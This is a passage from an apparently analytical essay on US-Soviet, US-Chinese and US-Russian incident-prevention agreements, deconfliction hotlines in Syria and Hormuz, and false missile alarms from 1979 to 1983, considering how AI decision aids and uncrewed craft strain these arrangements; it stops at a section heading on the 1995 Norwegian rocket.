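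Having naval officers handle complaints seems to have protected the IncSea agreement when relations worsened. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes what happened in April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The US Navy sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and complained of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed. The navy's leaders considered postponing the yearly review, but M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that the United States could seek redress at the review and that postponing it might let Moscow treat the agreement as broken. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the lavish outings of earlier years. The Soviet officers were somewhat hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.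 The visits continued in 1981, when the Soviet officers came to Washington.

The meetings had practical results. John Lehman, then secretary of the US Navy, said in 1983 that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Later that year a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed American ships in the Sea of Japan. The United States protested under INCSEA. The American admiral at the 1984 review found the Soviets very conciliatory, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Another member of his delegation thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. These are American recollections, and Soviet officers may have had other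 reasons, but this incentive would help explain why the reviews outlasted several political quarrels.

### Incident counts and détente

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, but he takes these figures from another article and does not define an incident. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review Incidents at Sea* (2018), a history by Winkler lists just over 300 reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces from 1972 to 2016, or about seven a year. The two counts probably use different thresholds for what counts as an incident.

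Reporting habits affect incident counts. In a message to the fleet, *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), U.S. Navy headquarters warned that commands were underreporting incidents with Russian forces and told them to report doubtful cases as violations. Such an order can raise the count even if Russian crews behave no differently.

Even if the fall from 100 to 40 is roughly right, INCSEA may not have caused all of it. Nixon and Brezhnev were improving relations generally under détente, and their governments signed nearly a dozen agreements at the same summit. American involvement in the Vietnam War, which had brought the two fleets close together, was ending. Satellites may also have replaced some reconnaissance flights near ships.

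Détente probably explains why the United States and the Soviet Union could sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, and part of the first drop in incidents, but much less of what followed. During the Middle East war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Détente had collapsed by early 1980, but in 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman still described incidents as far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was building up the fleet against the Soviet Union and had little reason to make the Soviets look good. If détente had been the main cause of the drop, incidents should have climbed back toward their old level after it collapsed.

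A clash in February 1988 is poor evidence of whether INCSEA, the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, works. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, and CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a think-tank study of rules for uncrewed craft, lists this among violations of such agreements. But the American ships were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters, and INCSEA applies to the high seas. The two governments dealt with the dispute in a separate statement on the law of passage.

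### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

INCSEA deals with ships and aircraft at sea. In June 1989 the heads of the American and Soviet armed forces signed a broader agreement that also covers ground units, border troops and the US Coast Guard when they operate near the other side in peacetime. The text, the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), lists four activities to prevent:

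- entering the other side's territory by accident or because of circumstances beyond the crew's control
- using a laser in a way that could hurt people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side's forces in a "special caution area", a region that both sides have agreed to designate
- interfering with command and control networks in a way that could cause harm.

The crew of an aircraft that strays over the border has to keep trying to reach the other side by radio. The other side gives instructions, and the aircraft either leaves or goes to a designated place, where the host looks after the crew and helps repair the equipment. The annexes give radio frequencies for each kind of contact, such as 121.5 megahertz between aircraft, and a table of phrases for people who lack a common language.

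The procedure for lasers could be useful to crews with opaque systems. Personnel who believe a laser is endangering them call the other side, which must check its equipment and stop using the laser if it could cause harm. The caller doesn't have to prove intent or explain how it detected the laser, and the receiver can comply without an argument about motives. A similar rule covers interference with networks, so an officer whose software flags jamming without explanation could still make a call that the other side can act on.

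The agreement took effect in January 1990, less than two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so there was little time to see whether it worked between the two rivals that had signed it.

### CUES and the US-China texts

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of its title because of its Cold War associations, but they adopted many of INCSEA's provisions, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Safety at Sea, Information Warfare, and Other Hindrances*. The two sides hold yearly consultations and keep the details confidential so that officers can speak freely. The agreement left out INCSEA's special signals, so officers could raise complaints after an encounter, but crews had fewer ways to communicate during one. The first special meeting under the agreement took place in Guam in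 September 2001, after the EP-3 collision that April.

Pedrozo, who had advised on the 1998 negotiations, opposed going further and signing a full INCSEA with China. He worried that it would raise the Chinese navy's standing and budget. He also objected that an agreement between navies would not cover the vessels doing most of the harassment. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, acting with government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship. Two months later Chinese fishing boats came within about 27 metres of another surveillance ship, USNS Victorious.

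CUES, which 21 countries adopted at a naval symposium in the Chinese city of Qingdao in April 2014, also covers navies but not coast guards or fishing fleets. Unlike the 1998 agreement, it provides standard signals. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* describes a list of English terms for radio use and coloured flares for different situations. Under CUES, commanders should avoid shining lights into a bridge or cockpit and aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at another country's ships.

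The code is not legally binding, and China had opposed earlier drafts that seemed to give it legal standing. It is also unclear how far the code applies in disputed waters, where it would help most, because a government that regards those waters as its own territory can argue that a foreign warship there is an intruder and that the encounter isn't an ordinary meeting at sea.

In November 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters, and in September 2015 they added a supplement on encounters between aircraft. Both documents draw on the collision regulations, civil aviation rules and CUES. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) reports that the memorandum also tells commanders not to point lasers at the other side's personnel and not to board or salvage its military vessels or aircraft without consent. The two militaries had therefore adopted most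 of INCSEA's content within three years of Pedrozo's article.

### How well crews have followed the rules near China

The agreed texts did not prevent a sharp rise in dangerous intercepts, in which one side's aircraft fly out to meet and follow the other's. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. The Pentagon released images and video of 15 cases, some showing fighters a few metres from American aircraft.

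The Pentagon chose which intercepts to call risky, so its total is less reliable than the individual videos. The total should also be compared with the number of flights. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a Beijing research group that tracks American flights, estimates that the US flies about a thousand reconnaissance sorties a year over the South China Sea alone. The Pentagon's total averages about 90 risky intercepts a year over a wider area, which is fewer than one for every ten of those flights. Most encounters were uneventful even in the worst period, although a single collision could start a crisis.

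American officials reported fewer risky intercepts by Chinese pilots after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The two militaries had not rewritten any of the rules, and the pilots had evidently been able to follow them all along, so the decline most likely came from orders or from the political mood.

Several complaints since then have come from American allies. In February 2025 Chinese warships held a live-fire exercise in the Tasman Sea, and Australian air traffic controllers first learned of it from an airline pilot who had heard the ships' radio warning. Dozens of flights changed course. China said it had given notice and broken no law, but a warning during the exercise gives far less notice than INCSEA's three to five days. Australia also accused Chinese fighters of releasing flares close to its patrol aircraft in February and October 2025. If Japan's account of the radar incident of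 December 2025 is right, Chinese pilots did something close to what commanders are meant to avoid under CUES.

Beijing argues that better rules would not help, because American surveillance close to China's coast causes the encounters. It took this position in 2001, when it told Washington that reconnaissance ships and aircraft in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, threatened its security. Its spokespeople said much the same in 2023. The Conversation's *Downing of US drone in Russian jet encounter prompts counterclaims of violations* explains that Washington regards the airspace over the zone as international and open to surveillance flights, and that China does not. Washington and Beijing lack the common ground that the American and Soviet navies had. Both navies wanted to sail wherever they liked, so they could write rules about how to behave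 without settling who was entitled to be there.

This argument has some merit, since aircraft that stay away can't collide with anyone, but it doesn't explain the data well. The Beijing group's estimates of American flights changed little between 2022 and 2024, while risky intercepts, by the American account, rose steeply and then fell. Surveillance gives China a reason to send up fighters, but how close they fly is a separate choice, which the rules cover.

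### Craft with no crew aboard

On 15 December 2016 the crew of an American survey ship, USNS Bowditch, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. A glider is a slow, torpedo-shaped robot that measures things like water temperature and salinity. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the Bowditch put a small boat in the water and took one of the gliders. The Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for it back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call but did not respond to the request, and sailed away. China said its sailors had picked up an unknown object that might endanger shipping, and it returned the glider five days later.

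The difficulty in this case was the glider's legal status, not communication, because the radio worked and a crew was there to speak for the glider. The US government called it a sovereign vessel that nobody else could touch. Under the law of the sea, a warship has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and a glider has neither. RSIS's *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024) concludes that maritime drones do not meet the legal requirements for either warships or weapons. The 2014 memorandum's salvage clause would have fitted the case well, but Shugart finds that the memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships.

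In the second, more violent case, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US Air Force MQ-9, a large surveillance drone, over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) reports that the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one of them hit its propeller. The operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said that the drone had crashed after manoeuvring abruptly, as JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023) reports. Russia also said that the drone had violated a zone declared by Russia for its war in Ukraine. The Pentagon then released the drone's video, in which a jet dumps fuel as it passes and the propeller later appears damaged. The video is strong evidence against the Russian account,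 though it can't show whether the pilot meant to hit the drone. The US and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the day after the collision, and neither side took the matter further.

Shugart argues that the Russian manoeuvres would have violated INCSEA if the aircraft had been crewed. The agreement defines aircraft as manned craft, so it does not cover an MQ-9. The 1989 agreement between the same two countries does, because it defines an aircraft as any military aircraft except spacecraft. But dumping fuel on an aircraft or flying in front of it counts as one of that agreement's four dangerous activities only in a special caution area. Jamming the drone's control link could count elsewhere too, since the text covers interference with signals that control equipment as well as personnel.

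The newer texts are also unclear about uncrewed systems. Shugart finds that CUES excludes uncrewed vessels from its definition of warships and provides no means of communicating with uncrewed systems. CNAS notes that CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft but would need changes to cover fully autonomous ones. The 2015 supplement is ambiguous about how a drone should avoid a collision. The International Maritime Organization is preparing a code for autonomous ships, but the code is meant for merchant shipping, and work on it has fallen behind the original target dates.

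Better definitions probably would not have saved the MQ-9. CNAS observes that no agreement can stop a state that has decided to break it. But a clear rule would have let the US Navy raise the collision at a yearly review as a plain violation, as it did with the Harlan County. That is a modest gain, but INCSEA seems to have changed behaviour this way in the past.

Neither incident injured anyone, which may partly explain why both happened and why neither escalated. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, suggests that states may take more risks around uncrewed aircraft than around crewed ones. Shugart adds that losing machines rather than people may ease pressure in a crisis, because leaders can more easily let the matter drop. Two incidents aren't enough to show which effect is stronger. The invented encounter between A and B is also more dangerous than either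 incident, because A's crew are within reach of the drone and must consider their own safety.

A radio call to an uncrewed craft may reach a remote pilot, the crew of a nearby ship, or nobody. An MQ-9's pilot sits in a ground station, possibly on another continent, and can talk through a radio on the aircraft as long as the satellite link holds. The crew of a ship like the Bowditch can answer for craft operating nearby. If the link fails, or the craft is working on its own, the calling crew gets no reply and may take the silence for a refusal. The 1989 agreement requires "aircrews" to monitor the radio when aircraft come into visual contact, and its negotiators had no reason to consider an aircraft without a crew. In the invented encounter, B's drone can't answer A's call. Only B's ship can explain what has happened, and it can do so only if it knows that A is calling the drone.

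### Signals that software can recognise

Encounter rules are easier to build into software than most diplomacy. A ship that is unable to manoeuvre shows two black balls by day or two red lights at night, and it can transmit the same status digitally. In American civil airspace, a drone that has lost its control link can broadcast the transponder code 7400. Fairly simple software can detect any of these signals through a camera or receiver, and an officer can check the result by looking out of the window or at a list of codes. Being able to check the result avoids much of the difficulty with a score like 0.87, which A's officers can neither explain to B nor correct. Proposed new signals, such as one showing that a craft is operating autonomously, would extend the same idea.

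Bans on provocative behaviour also make that behaviour a more reliable sign of an attack. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 encounters, 100 are real attacks, and 90 of the attackers first aim fire-control radar at their target. If crews also do this in one in a hundred harmless encounters, there will be about 1,000 harmless cases, and only about one radar warning in twelve will mean an attack. If a rule cuts the harmless rate to one in 10,000, there will be about ten such cases, and nine warnings in ten will mean an attack, even with no change to the software.

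The same arithmetic makes breaking the rule more dangerous. If A's captain switches on the weapons radar as a precaution, B's software will treat this as much stronger evidence of an attack than it would if crews did it every week. The rule therefore works best if each side's crews know how the other is likely to interpret a breach and have a quick way to say they made a mistake.

Software changes the old argument about whether to set fixed distances, because an engineer who programs an alert has to choose a number, while human officers can work with "well clear". Without an agreed number, each navy will choose its own and probably keep it secret, so a crew could set off the other side's alert while believing that it was well clear. Fixed distances would prevent this, but they would also show a hostile pilot exactly how close to come without setting off an alert, which is a good reason not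 to make distance the only test.

An attacker could also broadcast code 7400 to make its drone look harmless, so A's captain can treat the code as evidence but not as proof. The captain can check whether the drone behaves as B has said its drones do without a link, perhaps by circling or flying home. If it keeps coming straight at the ship, the captain has reason to doubt the signal. Software can make this comparison quickly, but only if its designers have included the signal among its inputs. Otherwise, A's screen will still show 0.87 even if B's watch officer sends the right code within seconds.

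## Deconfliction lines between forces in the same war zone

Encounter rules suit crews who meet by chance, but forces fighting in the same war cross paths every day, so their headquarters need to know in advance where the other side will be. The best-documented deconfliction line connected American and Russian forces in Syria.

Russia began bombing in Syria in late September 2015, a year after a US-led coalition started its air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019) recounts that a Russian general walked into the US defence attaché's offices in Baghdad and demanded that American aircraft stop flying over Syria. The American aircraft kept flying, and on 20 October the two governments signed a memorandum on air safety. It covered the conduct of aircrews, their radio frequencies and a communication line on the ground, according to *US, Russia sign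 memorandum on air safety in Syria* (Ferdinando, 2015).

### How the line over Syria worked

The American end of the line was in the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, and the Russian end was at Khmeimim air base in Syria. Officers staffed it around the clock. The Washington Times (2017) described the American telephone as an ordinary black plastic one from the 1990s. Two native Russian speakers interpreted for the Americans, Pressenza reported, and the Russians added English speakers only in late 2017. Calls were normally between colonels. Generals spoke in rare cases, according to Military Times' *US increases use of deconfliction hotline with Russia* (2017).

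The officers exchanged areas, times and altitudes. In a hypothetical call, the American officer says that two aircraft will be over a town from 14:00 to 16:00, between 6,000 and 7,000 metres. The Russian officer sees that a Russian bomber is due there at 15:00 and replies that it will stay below 5,000 metres, and neither officer has to say what the aircraft are for.

The memorandum excluded sharing targets or intelligence. According to Weiss and Ng, the Americans told the Russians just enough to keep them out of the way. President Vladimir Putin complained that October that the Americans would not tell Russia which targets were certainly terrorists, or even where it shouldn't bomb. A US law barred military cooperation with Russia, and commanders wanted to protect their own plans. A list of places not to bomb would also have shown Russia where to find US-backed rebels.

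The number of calls rose and fell with the fighting. US officials told Reuters there were 10 to 12 calls a day at one point in 2017, VOA reported, and by early October American officers counted 15 to 20. In December the team at Al Udeid called the work "sporadic", according to Proto Thema's *How one phone line keeps US, Russia from fighting in Syria* (2017). Russia announced several times that it was suspending the line but never shut it down. Both sides had agreed to keep their discussions private, which probably made it easier to keep talking after a public quarrel.

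Keeping ground forces apart was harder because, while both sides could see most of the aircraft over Syria on radar, nobody had a full picture of the dozens of armed groups on the ground. In 2017 a Russian general telephoned the coalition's commander at night and threatened to attack a small American base at al-Tanf unless the Americans left within 48 hours. A young airman on duty in Qatar had to interpret. The general backed down, and the coalition set up a separate cell for ground operations. Robert Hamilton, the US Army colonel who ran it with four interpreters, describes the work in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022).

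The two sides used the Euphrates as a boundary. With a few exceptions, Russian forces stayed to the west and American forces to the east. That autumn their officers met in Jordan and agreed on detailed new boundaries. Neither government is known to have approved the final text, but both forces generally respected it.

### Deir ez-Zor, September 2016

On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor after mistaking them for ISIS fighters. The US inquiry found that at least 15 people were killed, while Russia put the toll at 62. DW reported that analysts had earlier misidentified a Syrian vehicle as belonging to ISIS, which affected how they interpreted what they saw afterwards.

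The coalition told the Russians about the strikes in advance but gave the wrong location. According to *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops* (2016), the officer who called said the strikes would begin nine kilometres south of the airfield, when the plan was for nine kilometres south of the city. If the Russians had been given the right location, they might have objected before the bombing began.

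Once the bombing began, a Russian officer called the line and asked for his usual contact, who was away from the phone. Another officer offered to take a message, but the Russian hung up to try again later. On the second call the contact was still away, and the Russian chose to wait on hold. CNN (2016) reported the inquiry's finding that 27 minutes passed between the first call and the end of the strikes, during which 15 of the 32 strikes took place.

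Russia and Syria accused the United States of helping ISIS and of trying to wreck a ceasefire. The inquiry blamed human error. Its account of the calls is one-sided because Russian officials did not take part in the inquiry, but a headquarters planning to attack Syrian troops would have had little reason to announce the strikes to Russia, Syria's ally.

The inquiry also recommended a review of the coalition's targeting, which had combined a deliberate process that takes days or weeks with a faster one for targets that appear suddenly. Air University's *US Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* adds that the inquiry recommended giving urgent messages to whoever was available. That would have been a simple fix, since the Russian caller had already reached the right room with information that could stop the bombing.

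### Khasham, February 2018

On the evening of 7 February 2018, 300 to 500 fighters with tanks and artillery attacked a position near Khasham, east of the Euphrates, held by a US-allied Syrian militia and its American advisers. The coalition had watched the force gather for a week and had reminded the Russians by telephone that its people were there. It called them again when the shelling began, and the line stayed open throughout the fighting. Coalition aircraft and artillery struck the attackers for more than three hours, according to *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018) from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East.

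The Pentagon said the Russians had assured it that no Russians were involved, RFE/RL reported. But many of the attackers worked for Wagner, a Russian private military company. Russia's defence ministry described them as Syrian militiamen who had been looking for ISIS fighters without telling the Russian command. Russia's foreign ministry later acknowledged that several dozen citizens of Russia and other former Soviet states had been killed or injured. American estimates at the time put the death toll at about 100.

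The Russian officers may have lied, or they may have had no authority over Wagner's men. Either way, the call could not stop the attack. It did help keep the Russian and American militaries from fighting each other, because the Russians gave up their main reason to retaliate when they denied that the attackers were theirs. The denial also removed a reason for the Americans to hold back, and the attackers suffered heavily as a result.

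### The Il-20, September 2018

Israel had its own arrangement with Russia, because its aircraft often attacked Iranian targets in Syria. On 17 September 2018 Israeli F-16s struck a site in Latakia, near the Russian base. Syrian air defences fired back and hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft instead, killing all 15 people aboard.

Moscow said that Israel had called only a minute before the strike and given a misleading location, making it impossible to guide the Il-20 to safety. It also accused the Israeli pilots of using the larger aircraft as cover, according to Informed Comment (2018). Russian Aviation's *IDF source claims Israel warned Russia much earlier than minute before airstrike* (2018) quoted an Israeli military source who insisted that the warning came "much earlier than one minute ahead". Israel blamed Syria. Israel Hayom's *Russia blames Israel entirely for plane shot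 down over Syria* (2018) reported that Putin was milder than his defence ministry and spoke of a chain of tragic accidents.

Israel had a reason to call late, since Russia was Syria's ally and could have passed the warning on. But the late call does not fully explain the loss. By Russia's own timeline, the F-16 made the manoeuvre that drew the Syrian fire about twenty minutes after the strikes. Russian officers with a working link to the Syrian missile crews would have had time to tell them where the Il-20 was. The communication failure that led to the Il-20 crew's deaths may therefore have been between Russia and Syria.

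### Ukraine and Iran

The United States and Russia opened another line on 1 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine. It connected US European Command in Germany with the Russian defence ministry. In November an American official told Reuters that the United States had used it only once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure. This does not necessarily mean the line failed, because American forces were not fighting in Ukraine and there were few flights and no shared front to discuss. In Syria, by contrast, both air forces were bombing the same province.

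It is less clear what happened in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. In May, before the US Navy began an operation to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz, a senior US official privately told Iran about it, according to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026). Iran wanted to prevent the operation and attacked ships despite the notice.

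In June, after the US and Iran had signed a ceasefire memorandum, the mediators announced a communication line to avoid incidents in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the *Joint Statement* (2026) published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. US Vice President JD Vance said Iran would send an officer of the Revolutionary Guard, its most powerful military force, to sit with a CENTCOM officer in Doha, according to Aaj TV's *US, Iran to open unprecedented CENTCOM-IRGC military channel* (2026). The Guard's spokesman called the hotline a "sheer lie", Euronews' *IRGC denies direct hotline with US* (2026) reported. A day later, Press TV's *Iran-US communication line in Hormuz political, not military; transit rules unchanged* (2026) cited an Iranian security source who confirmed a line but described it as political. An unnamed American official then told the Wall Street Journal that the military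 channel was open and in use, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

Within weeks Iran attacked three more ships, and the United States bombed Iranian radars, air defences and more than 60 small boats, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026). Even if the channel existed, it was built to prevent accidents, and these attacks were deliberate. Publicity probably hurt the channel too. Media close to the Guard had presented it as proof of Iran's sovereignty over the strait, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 22, 2026* (2026). American and Russian officers in Syria had avoided this sort of argument by keeping their talks private.

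### Plans, assessments and speed

The Syria line lasted for years although the two governments disagreed about who the enemy was. This was possible because officers usually used it to share plans rather than assessments. The receiving officer can check a plan against what radar then shows, as with the notices that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange. The caller doesn't need to explain why anyone chose the target, so it matters little if the choice came from an opaque system.

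The line worked less well when a caller had to correct an assessment. At Deir ez-Zor the Russians had to tell the coalition that it had misidentified its targets, and at Khasham the Americans had to ask whose fighters were attacking.

Speed is a more serious problem for these lines than opacity. Suppose one notice takes five minutes, including interpretation and reading back the coordinates, so a single telephone can handle 12 an hour. If AI decision aids help a staff approve 30 strikes an hour, each hour adds 18 strikes that must either wait or go ahead unannounced. The log the other side relies on will then be wrong, which is more dangerous than having no log, because officers may let their own forces enter an area they believe is empty.

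Headquarters need fewer calls if they reserve whole areas for hours at a time, as they did with the Euphrates boundary. This works well if the two sides' forces are in separate places. It would not have saved the Syrian troops at Deir ez-Zor, who were inside the area where the coalition was looking for targets.

### Exchanging notices automatically

The two sides' computers could also exchange routine notices directly. When a planner approves a mission, software would send its area, altitudes, and start and end times in a fixed format. The receiving system would compare these with its own side's plans and alert an officer if they overlapped. Drone delivery companies have shared airspace around Dallas in a similar way since 2024, although they answer to one regulator and lose little by revealing a route.

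Automation would have fixed some of what went wrong in Syria. Software that copied the coordinates from the approved plan would not have confused the city with the airfield, and a stop message could have set off an alarm at every desk. But Israel would still have decided how early to warn Russia, and Russian officers would still not have controlled Wagner's men.

The hardest objection to answer is that notices disclose too much. Beyond the individual missions, a few thousand notices together reveal a force's habits, such as which routes it prefers and how its activity changes before an offensive, and machine learning is good at finding such patterns. Cryptographic methods can in principle let two computers check whether their plans overlap without revealing anything else, but a rival could submit invented plans to search for real ones. If one aircraft is somewhere on a grid of 1,024 squares,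 and each invented plan can cover half of the remaining possible squares, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find it. The two sides could limit the number of queries, but this would also limit how many genuine missions they could check.

False notices are a proven problem. In 2017 Russian forces fired artillery and missiles just in front of the American-backed militia to stop its advance, sometimes close enough to wound its fighters. Hamilton recalls that the Russians would first call or email to say they believed ISIS was in the area. The Americans would reply that their partners were there and ask the Russians to cancel, but most of the strikes went ahead. Russia also asked for an exclusive zone 130 kilometres wide and 30 deep on the American side of the river. The coalition's commander ignored the request. A system that accepted notices automatically would have let Russia claim that zone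 by sending a message. Automatic replies should therefore confirm only that a notice has arrived, and officers should handle any dispute by telephone. Hamilton found it useful to have an interpreter in the room, because a commander could mute the line and ask what the Russian speaker really meant.

Enemies that share a data link could also use it to break into each other's networks. Each side could receive the notices on an isolated computer and pass them inward through hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Digital signatures would show who had sent a notice, but not whether it was true. A false notice, like a false lost-link code, could disguise an attack, so showing the notice beside a decision aid's threat score would be safer than letting it change the score. The officer would then have to reconcile the two, possibly dozens of times an hour.

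## False alarms and mistaken shootdowns involving automated systems

At Deir ez-Zor, analysts misidentified their targets while the Russian officer who could have corrected them waited on hold. In the cases below, a computer supplied part of the assessment. None of these computers is known to have used machine learning, but the cases are the closest evidence of how crisis channels perform when militaries use AI decision aids. Most involve false warnings of missile attacks or crews that shot down the wrong aircraft. In the last case, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and had to explain it.

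### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, gathered data from warning satellites and radars and passed its results to other American command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack, meant for a computer test, got into NORAD's live warning display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, and NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. But the satellites and some radars also sent data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers noticed within a minute that these sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

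Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off in the meantime, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is closer to the event, though he was defending his own department.

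The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a different cause. At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's second memorandum to Carter, reports that SAC's display later showed 2,020 missiles and that, twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display began to show 200. NORAD's screen showed nothing, because its data arrived by another route.

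*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of an investigation by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Officers distrusted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The alert still lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

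One of these false alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. By Gates's account, Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Gates dates the incident to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about the right hour and its false readings were close to the numbers Gates gives.

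### What a message to Moscow could have done

The Moscow-Washington link was working throughout. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a Pentagon paper (Drennon 1977), estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an official message from Moscow took about ten minutes.

The two governments had also agreed on a set of coded messages, which came into force in March 1977. Each code word and number stood for a full text both sides already held, so nobody had to draft or translate anything. Either government could send ATOM 222 to report that a missile warning system had detected unidentified objects and to request urgent clarification. ATOM 444 meant that a missile without a nuclear warhead had gone astray and might cross a border. The agreement apparently stayed secret until 2013, according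 to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

ATOM 222 seems to fit the alarm of November 1979 exactly, but there is no sign that anyone sent it, and it would probably not have helped. American officers established from their own sensors that the alarm was false in about the time it would have taken to ask Moscow. The Soviet government would have denied a launch even if it had launched missiles, so Washington would have learned very little from a denial.

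A message explaining the American response might have been more useful. The United States had launched fighters and a command aircraft without telling Moscow why, whereas in 1967 Johnson had told Kosygin why American carrier aircraft were in the air. The Soviet leadership seems to have learned of the false alarm from the American press. On 14 November 1979 Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied on 4 December, calling his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American alert measures might respond with their own and start a chain reaction. An official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

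Washington could have sent such a message without knowing what had gone wrong. This matters for opaque systems, whose faults may take a long time to explain, as faults in NORAD's computers already did. Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, reported in March 1980 that four months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault. But governments also have reasons to keep quiet, since telling a rival about a false alarm means admitting that their warning system can fail. Brown wanted to fix the 1980 faults with little publicity, partly because he did not want the Soviets to lose confidence in the American system.

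### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked these warnings, had to say whether they were real. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstruct the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its sensors. Near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and high clouds over a missile base in Montana lined up, and the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors. The reflections resembled the hot gases from a missile in infrared.

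Petrov thought the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles, and he knew the system had flaws. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided in under five minutes and later attributed his decision to "a funny feeling in my gut". The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so his report that it was false was one opinion among several. At least three more command centres stood between his bunker and a decision, and Soviet forces generally planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is therefore probably too strong, although nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

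Moscow could have used ATOM 222 to ask Washington about the launches. But a Soviet fighter had shot down the Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations were so poor that an American denial would have carried little weight. Soviet radars offered a better test because they did not require trusting the Americans. They would have detected real warheads rising above the horizon up to 15 minutes before impact, though waiting for the radars would have used up about half of the 30 minutes' warning that the satellites were meant to provide.

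The Soviet Union apparently drew a similar conclusion. Forden and colleagues report that the next year it began watching the same missile fields with another satellite from a very different angle, so that sunlight could cause false detections on only one satellite at a time.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

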